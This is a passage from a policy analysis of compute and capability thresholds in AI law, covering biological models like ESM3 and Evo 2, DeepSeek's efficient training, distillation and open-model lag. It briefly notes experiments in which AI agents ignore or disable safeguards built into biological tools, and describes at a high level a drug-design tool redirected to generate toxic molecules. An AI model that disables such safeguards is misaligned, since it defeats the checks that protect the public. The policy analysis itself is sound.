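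The last remedy is to use other laws. EU export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding the weights could slow their spread to other countries, but it would not address misuse inside the EU, and a broadly worded entry could burden ordinary scientific collaboration. Qureshi and colleagues also mention the proposed EU Biotech Act, which could require risk assessments for biological tools. That would avoid arguments about whether a model is general-purpose, but a requirement for every biological tool would cover many harmless ones.

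### How dangerous the omission is

The Act's omission of ESM3 is a serious failure only if models like it substantially increase the danger of a biological attack, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Qureshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Peppin, Reuel, Casper and others, who argue that current biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. Peppin and colleagues also find few robust models of biological risk on which to base an assessment. If they are right, a definition that covered ESM3 today would be over-inclusive.

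In reply, Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They say Peppin and colleagues expect a tool to matter only if it can change the outcome by itself. They counter with a 2020 model by Sandberg and Nelson, in which help with several steps increases the chance of success even if no single step becomes easy.

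The reasoning is simple to illustrate. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all seven is the product of the chances of completing each:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Suppose, as an illustration, that a tool made each of four steps 20% more likely to succeed. The overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.2^4, or about 2.1. This doubling matters less if an attacker must also get past a very hard step that the tool doesn't affect. If the chance of passing that step is one in a thousand, the overall chance can't be higher, however good the tool is. Sceptics think that laboratory work and materials are obstacles of this kind. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their chain compresses such barriers into a single step, and that they based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, not measurements.

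Hopkins's concern is that, while chatbots might help more people attempt an attack, biological models might make an attack far more destructive, for example by helping someone design a more transmissible disease. A small chance of an attack succeeding would then be less reassuring. Hopkins presents this as a future capability, so it better supports having a legal power ready than using it on ESM3 now.

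The available measurements suggest that ESM3-open is not very dangerous. Hayes et al. removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, mainly those resembling proteins from viruses or from organisms on an American list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14% of the function keywords. They then measured how well the model's predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with the actual effects, where 1 would be perfect. For viral proteins, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a simple method with no knowledge of the protein family. For other proteins, it hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. The filters had less effect on predictions of viral protein structures, where accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

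The outside experts who reviewed the release all agreed that its benefits greatly outweighed its risks, although the developer had organised the review. Qureshi and colleagues do not weigh these filters in their assessment, though filtering is an imperfect safeguard for a model that users can download and modify. They also write that the three sizes share the same core functionality. The sizes do handle the same kinds of task, but their results differ. After similar extra training, the small model solved 14% of a set of difficult design problems and the large one solved 45%.

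The case for some legal oversight depends more on later models than on ESM3-open. In May 2026 Biohub released a new family of protein models, with weights that anyone can download. One of them had already helped to design proteins that attached to five medical targets in laboratory tests. According to *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's safety team assessed the risks before the release, and Biohub's online platform restricts work on controlled pathogens and toxins. Those restrictions don't apply to downloaded copies, and Biohub probably had no duty to assess the risks under the Commission's present guidelines.

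## The 2023 US order and its lower threshold for biological models

ESM3 falls outside the EU's systemic-risk rules because they cover only general models. The United States briefly had a rule based on training data instead, which would probably have covered the largest version of ESM3 without anyone having to decide whether proteins are a language. The rule was part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models, and set a general compute threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins or DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

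Companies above either threshold had to tell the government what they were training and how they protected the work from attackers. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. It didn't require a licence, so the developer of a harmless model covered by mistake would have had to spend time complying and do some testing, but could still have released the model.

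### Two definitions in one order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives two definitions of the models it covers. The first, of a "dual-use foundation model", is mostly about capability. Such a model performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards don't exempt a model. But the model must also be trained on broad data, be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters".

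A developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it, so the order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting. The two compute thresholds were to apply until it did. The first definition relies on subjective judgements, while the second uses objective criteria that a developer can check for itself, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a comparison of American and European definitions.

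The order doesn't make clear whether a model had to meet both the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the technical threshold. *Legal Considerations* treats the thresholds as a placeholder, so that a developer would need to look only at compute and data. However, the duty to report fell on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". In a proposal in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce described its reporting rules as intended for dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions. If a model had to pass both tests, the biological threshold would have covered very little, because a model trained only on proteins is hard to describe as trained on broad data or useful in a wide range of contexts. The drafters probably intended the placeholder reading, since it would be strange to set a special threshold for biological models and then exclude most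 of them by definition.

### The threshold's short life

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies developing potential dual-use models in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. The proposal applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations. The department said it would cover biological models above 10^23 in "a separate survey".

The department seems to have given the lower threshold little thought. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, all well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the order's minimum compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". That was roughly true of the 10^26 threshold, but the order's minimum was 10^23, the threshold for biological models. At least one biological model had passed 10^23 the year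 before, and hundreds of ordinary language models would pass it if it applied to them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized the proposal. The legal database AGORA lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

No federal rule appears to have replaced the biological threshold. The closest measure came five days before the revocation, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) justifies the restrictions partly by the military potential of biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools. The rule controls equipment and doesn't require anyone to report a model. The state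 laws and the 2026 federal bill have a single threshold of 10^26 and apply only to foundation models, although some proposals would bring back thresholds for particular fields.

### Which models crossed 10^23

The best survey from the time of the order is Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covered nearly a hundred models. The one biological model it singled out as above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens:

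6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the threshold. But Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotech company, developed the model, and the reporting rules that Commerce proposed applied only to Americans and to people and organisations in the United States. So the developers of the clearest example of a model above the biological threshold probably had no duty to report it.

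American models soon followed. The large version of ESM3, announced in June 2024, used about ten times the threshold. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, very probably passed it too. It has 40 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 420 billion tokens, less than a third of the number that known protein sequences alone would provide. Arc Institute released Evo 2 in 2025, after the order had ended.

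Epoch AI's first survey found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold, and estimated that the compute used for biological models was growing eight to ten times a year. At that rate, most new models that ranked as high in compute would have crossed the threshold within about a year. Using a larger data set, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* later found that compute had grown quickly between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed noticeably. Epoch AI's latest collection has 1,196 models, and the largest reported runs are still around 10^24. Nobody knows how many of the models are above 10^23, because Epoch AI could estimate compute for only a small subset of them.

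### Whether crossing the threshold meant danger

Training compute probably doesn't matter very much for what a biological model can do. Epoch AI now thinks that these models depend more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities someone would want for misuse. A developer who trains a small model on carefully chosen laboratory measurements may get further with a particular problem than one who trains a huge model on every protein in the databases.

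The models above the threshold fit this view. xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than smaller protein models on most benchmarks and could produce new sequences with plausible structures, but these results show general skill with proteins, and a regulator can learn little from them about whether the model would help an attacker. Evo 2's developers removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from its training data, and assessed and tested its risks before release. The threshold would therefore have applied to developers who took more precautions than almost any others working on biological models.

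A biological model can also be influential without being large. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's latest collection are modified versions of an earlier model, and the most common starting point by far is the ESM-2 family, whose largest version used fewer than 10^23 operations in training. Specialised models that predict particular properties of proteins need even less compute, about a tenth of what the top protein language models use, by Epoch AI's count.

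The threshold was a reasonable way to get early warning of surprises from the largest training runs. In 2023 nobody knew what a biological model a hundred times larger than existing ones would be able to do, and the order required only reports. The threshold was much less suitable for finding the tools that were already dangerous.

### The parameter floor and the word "primarily"

Even for large models, the wording left two gaps. The first came from the requirement of "tens of billions of parameters" in the capability definition. A fairly small model can still cross the compute threshold if it trains on enough data. With 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of DNA, for example:

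6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This model would be above the biological threshold but well below the parameter floor. If models had to meet both definitions, its developer would have had nothing to report.

Such a model would be unusual in protein research, because there isn't enough data. Epoch AI puts the known stock at about 7 billion protein sequences with an average of 200 amino acids each, or 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer who trained on all of them once would need a model of about 12 billion parameters to reach 10^23 operations. The floor mattered more for ordinary biological models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the floor excluded nearly all specialised ones from the first definition of a dual-use foundation model, even if a red team had shown that they gave serious help with a weapon.

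The other gap came from the word "primarily", which the order doesn't define. Epoch AI reads it as a majority of the training data. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for scientists, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on large databases of proteins and genes. But most of its training data was text, so the general threshold of 10^26 applied, and Galactica was far below it.

A larger model could have made much more use of the gap. Epoch AI considers a model trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. If its developer included all the known protein sequences, they would make up 14% of the training data. The share of compute spent on them would be roughly

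0.14 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 14 times the biological threshold. The model would have learned from every known protein, and it might equal or surpass a purely biological model that had to be reported, but its developer would owe the government no report.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Mainly biological sequences? | Above the threshold for its type? | Meets the parameter floor? |
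|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3, large version | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes, if data on protein structure counts | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | Very probably above 10^23 | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Galactica | 120 billion | Above 10^23 | No, mostly text | No | Yes |
| Small DNA model (hypothetical) | 5 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No |
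| General model with all known proteins (hypothetical) | About 170 billion | 10^25 | No, 14% | No | Yes |

Drafters could close the second gap by counting only the operations spent on biological data, regardless of the model's other training data. Developers would need to keep separate records for each kind of data. The change would also cover any model trained with 10^25 operations if more than 1% of its data were biological sequences, which might include some chatbots with no special ability in biology.

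### Tools below any threshold

Neither gap matters for most specialised tools, because they are trained with far fewer than 10^23 operations. In comments on the order, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio told the government that specialised design tools, as well as foundation models, create the danger of more harmful weapons.

The best-known demonstration involved chemistry. MegaSyn, a small company's drug-design tool, generates molecules and scores them, normally deducting points from any it predicts will be toxic. In a 2022 experiment, the company's researchers reversed this penalty, and the tool generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates in a few hours.

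They made none of the molecules, and predictions of toxicity are often wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily someone could produce a weapon. It is still good evidence about how easily someone could redirect a useful tool. They mainly changed the goal, a change that no measure of training compute would reflect.

MegaSyn would also have been outside the biological threshold at any size, because it works with small molecules and the order's lower threshold applied only to biological sequences. To be covered, a chemical design tool would have had to pass 10^26 operations, the same threshold as a chatbot, even though the order's capability definition lists chemical weapons alongside biological ones. This was a large omission, since small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's latest collection.

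The most systematic attempt to find out how common such tools are is the Global Risk Index, which the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team divided biological tools into eight categories, including protein engineering, the prediction of pathogens' properties, and the design and automation of experiments. The team found 1,131 tools and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. It then gave each of the 57 a combined score based on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability.

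RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", its category of highest concern. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case assessment, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that 61.5% of the tools of highest concern are fully open source, which works out to 8 of the 13.

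The team selected the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the results don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. Availability was also part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable private one. The scores are meant to help researchers choose which tools to test further, and they don't establish that a tool would help an attacker in practice. The public version of the index doesn't name the 57 tools, so outsiders can't compare them with the order's threshold, but Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and open data.

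Few of these tools have any safeguards against misuse. BISI puts the share at 3% of 375 biological tools. Epoch AI found 3.2% in its much larger collection, and only 1.4% when it excluded general language models. Some of the tools without safeguards hardly need them, such as a model that predicts how well an enzyme works in detergent. The order's reporting duties would have given the developers of the others a reason to check for misuse risks, but the order covered hardly any of them.

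### Agents that operate biological tools

All the definitions so far apply to one model at a time, which makes sense if most of the danger comes from a single model. But developers now sell AI agents, general models that carry out long tasks by planning and operating other software, which can include biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have capabilities that aren't apparent when testers evaluate either alone.

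A protein-design tool and a general agent can make up for each other's weaknesses. The tool can do things that no chatbot can do alone, but its user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the input correctly, often write some code, and interpret the output. A general agent may be poor at designing proteins but good at all of these tasks. Evaluators who tested only the tool could reasonably conclude that only specialists can use it, and those who tested only the agent could conclude that it can't design anything dangerous. These conclusions could both be correct, but evaluators would learn little from them about what a person could do with the tool and the agent together.

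A compute threshold does not help here. If the agent took 10^26 operations to train and the tool took 10^21, adding the tool's compute to the agent's would increase the total by 0.001%.

The Frontier Model Forum also expects agents to weaken the distinction between available and restricted tools. An agent might recreate part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a user retrain a model to restore knowledge that its developer had filtered out. People without expertise might even have agents build new tools for narrow tasks. A regulator's list of dangerous tools would then always be out of date. If a user and an agent built a tool in an afternoon, it would have no developer in the sense these laws intend, and probably nobody would report it.

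The brief is preliminary, and much of it is about what agents may do soon. But it cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools won't be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

A law that defines covered systems model by model could still reduce some of the risk from small biological tools without covering the tools themselves. The most capable agents are built on very large general models, which current laws are most likely to cover, and a regulator could require the developers of those models to test them with biological tools attached. The Forum recommends evaluations of this kind. Such a requirement would do nothing about agents built on models below the threshold, and it would do less about agents built on models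 whose weights anyone can download and modify.

### Expertise, laboratories and the cost to academic science

The sceptics' point about laboratory work applies to these tools as much as to ESM3. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that using many advanced tools also takes substantial expertise in biology and computing. Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND report about AI and biological weapons, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra was more worried about open tools, including those from universities, than about those of drug companies, which mostly keep their tools and data private.

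Agents weaken the argument about expertise more than the argument about laboratories. An agent can explain a program's output to a beginner, but it can't give them hands-on laboratory experience or materials. Automated laboratories that accept orders online may eventually reduce these obstacles too.

The other objection is that the burden could fall on universities, which produce the vast majority of published biological models and could count as "companies" under Commerce's definition. At the prices Heim and Koessler use for language models, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000. Based on Epoch AI's figures for biological models, it would cost several hundred thousand dollars. A well-funded academic group could afford either, so the cost of compute keeps universities below a threshold of 10^26 operations but not below one of 10^23.

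The Commerce Department estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with its proposed rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. A large technology company would barely notice this, but a university group might have to give the job to the researcher who built the model. Some of the requirements would also make little sense for academic work. For example, the order required developers to report how they protect their model weights from theft, but many academic groups publish theirs.

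A threshold low enough to cover most specialised tools would greatly increase these costs. The index team searched through 1,131 tools and rated 13 Red. It didn't score most of the rest, but a law that covered all of them would mainly burden people doing harmless research. Many would struggle to find out whether the law covered them, because biological models are built in so many ways that their compute is hard to estimate.

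The order also directed officials to set up a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, in which suppliers would check both the sequence and the customer. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* remarks that such provisions might seem surprising in an order about AI. Screening doesn't depend on how a model is defined, so it applies to a dangerous design whether it came from a huge model, a tiny one or an agent using both, and it places no burden on developers of harmless models. It does depend on suppliers taking part and on software that recognises unfamiliar designs, and it would not stop anyone from making a toxic chemical.

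## DeepSeek and capable models trained with little compute

Small biological tools fall below compute thresholds because they are narrow, but a general model can also fall below them if its developer needs less compute than legislators expected, as DeepSeek did. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and in January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Both had open weights, so anyone could download them. They performed about as well as leading American models of the previous few months, but were trained with less than half the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

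### The arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so the estimate is

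6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 3% of the American one. If all 671 billion parameters had been active for each token, training on the same text would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. It saved money mainly by needing fewer computing operations, since the price of each operation was not especially low. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, the same operations would have cost about $2.3 million.

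In DeepSeek's tests, V3 was roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It answered fewer factual questions correctly in English than either and was slightly worse than Claude at software engineering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models in academic fields.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, which lets readers compare models' scores with their training compute. It calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

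| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes |
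| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so small differences mean little. Even so, V3 is a better model than GPT-4 but falls below the EU threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute.

### More efficient training

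Part of the gap between compute and capability comes from methods that get more out of each operation, such as mixtures of experts and better training data. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms double the effective compute of language models about every eight months, or multiply it by 2.8 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t years is then

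C(t) = C(0) / 2.8^t

An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.6 × 10^24 in a year, 1.3 × 10^24 in two years and less than 5 × 10^23 in three. The compute needed would fall from the American threshold to the European one in a little over two years.

V3 was close to this trend. The formula predicts a sixfold saving over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, and V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, so the real saving was probably somewhat larger. Progress seems to have continued at a similar pace. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency between Kimi K2, from July 2025, and Kimi K3, from 2026.

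A regulator who checked DeepSeek's chip records would find that its training compute figure for V3 was about right. That figure counts every operation but doesn't measure how much the model learned from each one. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They expect such methods to make current thresholds obsolete.

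No single compute threshold can avoid covering too many models and also catch capable ones trained with little compute. A regulator could lower the threshold every year as training becomes more efficient, but it would then cover more of the weaker models trained with older methods. In Europe, the pressure is to raise the threshold. Pinsent Masons quoted a comment in July 2025 that many models were probably above it and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

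### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because a model can imitate a better model's worked examples instead of discovering how to solve problems itself. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning this way. This was part of V3's final stage of training, which took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%.

V3's total includes the compute used to train on those examples but not the compute used to produce the R1 model. Adding it would change little in this case, because R1 was built on V3, and Epoch AI estimates that the updated R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, still well below the EU threshold.

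The omission matters much more if the teacher is far larger. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on answers from a model that took 10^26, the Commission's guidelines still count the smaller one as a model of about 10^24. The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from sufficiently large ones, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe. But always counting the teacher's compute would be a poor solution, because a small model that had learned only to summarise emails would be treated as if it were as large as its teacher.

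DeepSeek now also uses distillation to combine its own models. For the V4 series, DeepSeek (2026) trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's training compute was 97% of the EU threshold before any later training, which the EU also counts. Later training would only have to add about 3% to take V4-Pro over the threshold, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that later training added about a fifth to R1's compute. V4-Pro's legal status could therefore depend on how much of the specialists' training counts towards the total. The Commission also permits an error of 30%, which is about ten times the remaining gap.

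### Computation spent on answers

A reasoning model such as R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model of V3's size takes about 4 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 40 times as many operations. The answer may be much better as a result, but the model's training compute stays the same, because it includes the training that taught the model to reason but not the reasoning it does for users.

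Gundlach and colleagues discuss a simple model by Villalobos and Atkinson in which a developer can halve the training compute, double the compute spent on each answer, and get the same performance. This substitution can't work without limit, and DeepSeek's V4 series gives an idea of where it stops. V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. When allowed to think for longer, it did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it still did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. That makes sense, since extra thinking can help a model find a proof but not recall a fact it never learned.

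In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the emerging British code all count only the compute used in training. Ansari concludes that training thresholds still help identify models that deserve a closer look, but can't address what happens after training.

Adding answer-time computation to the thresholds would be difficult, because it varies between users. The developer of an open model doesn't know how much computation people use per answer on their own computers. A more practical rule would be to test models with a high limit on answer-time computation, which would make the law depend on capability instead of compute.

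### What the EU could do

The European Commission could use its power of designation on a model like V3 or R1. Both clearly count as general-purpose, so they don't have ESM3's protection from designation. For models that power agents, the Commission says autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The power of designation remains in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes that summer's amendments.

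The Commission appears not to have used this power on any DeepSeek model, partly because of timing. R1 came out seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and by the time they did, GPT-5 was about to overtake it by eight points on Epoch AI's index.

The legal standard also complicates designation, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind theirs. The Commission might have to rely on the model's impact instead, such as its number of users. By contrast, the original GPT-4 would be presumed to pose systemic risk if it were released in Europe today, although its developer could probably rebut the presumption.

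One American rule does apply at V3's level of compute. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, a Treasury regulation that took effect in January 2025 requires investors to notify the government of certain transactions with Chinese companies involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. But the rule regulates American investors, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model for danger.

### The "meek models" argument

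If efficiency keeps improving, the problem might extend well beyond a few Chinese models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that "meek" models, those trained on small budgets, will eventually come close to the best models, even if the leading companies increase their spending exponentially.

The argument starts from diminishing returns. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and researchers have found that loss falls with compute C roughly as

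L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As a model approaches this floor, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from better algorithms (a 2.8-fold gain each year) and cheaper hardware (a 1.4-fold gain). With these figures, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending over $300 million on a model.

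The result depends on the growth rates continuing and on both developers training on the same kind of data with the same algorithms, although companies increasingly keep their methods secret. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

The most doubtful assumption is that similar loss means similar ability. Gundlach and colleagues admit that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in skill. For example, only a few tokens in a text may depend on knowing arithmetic. They also show that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it only 0.5% of the time. Their model also assumes that AI imitates human text, but developers now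 also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and nobody knows whether the same floor applies to that training.

Their own data was inconclusive. The best models' lead over models in a fixed, low price range had shrunk sharply, but their lead over small models with a fixed number of parameters seemed to be constant or growing.

### How far the followers trailed in 2026

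There is more evidence about open models than about models trained with little compute. Researchers usually measure open models' lag as the time since the best closed model reached the best open model's current score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that agents can complete.

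The lag may be longer for hacking, one of the main concerns of frontier laws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a figure of six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public benchmarks probably overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

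These figures show that abilities spread quickly, but not that the leaders' advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for the first five months of 2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear trend either. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo was 175. However, Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would catch up if those rates continued.

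The difference in the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Mozilla's figures, a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When closed models could manage one-hour tasks, open models could manage tasks of about 35 minutes, and when closed models can manage twelve hours, open models can manage about seven.

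The leading open models also take a lot of compute to train. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, so it would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens. V4-Pro trained on twice that many, so K3 is very probably above the threshold. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot AI also didn't market K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. The best open models have kept up partly because their developers use much more compute than they did in 2024.

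V4-Flash is a better test of the argument. It used about a quarter less compute than V3 did 16 months earlier, but DeepSeek reports that its reasoning is comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So a fairly modest model was only a few months behind on reasoning, as Gundlach and colleagues would predict. Its weaker knowledge and worse results on difficult agent tasks suggest that large models keep an advantage in the areas that may matter most for serious harm.

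### Whether thresholds still catch new dangers first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Better algorithms help every developer, so a company with ten times the compute will usually still have the better model. If some future model can give real help with a weapon, the first one will probably be among the most expensive ever trained, and its developer will be legally required to look for the danger. Cheaper models with the same ability will come later, when governments know what to expect. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which only large organisations have such models a "governance window".

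This is a good reason to keep a threshold, but the time before followers catch up seems to be short. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by 2.8 times a year, they alone would take more than two years to cut it tenfold. The measured lags are mostly between three and seven months, because well-funded followers also use distillation, longer reasoning and a lot of their own compute. A few months may be enough to fix the most important software flaws that a new model can find, but they are not enough to prepare hospitals for a new kind of biological attack.

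The later copies may also be more dangerous than the original. A company that finds a hazardous ability in its own model can restrict access or block certain requests, but users can remove the safeguards from a similar model that is free to download. If that model is below the threshold, its developer may have had no duty to test for the danger, even though it was widely known by then.

The defence also works only if the threshold is low enough to cover the leading model. The EU's threshold has been low enough, at least for the models whose compute Epoch AI has estimated. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed GPT-5 and covered Grok 4, if rough estimates of their training compute are right. GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025, and was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 scored slightly lower with more than seven times as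 much.

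## California, New York and Illinois: one threshold of 10^26 operations

The three American states with laws on frontier AI all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have missed GPT-5. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The states copied the order's general threshold but not its lower one for biological models. Since 2024, legislators have rewritten almost every other part of the definition, and the changes have mostly made specialised models less likely to meet it.

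### SB 1047 and its veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that passed in August 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, be able to shut the model down, and hire an auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon.

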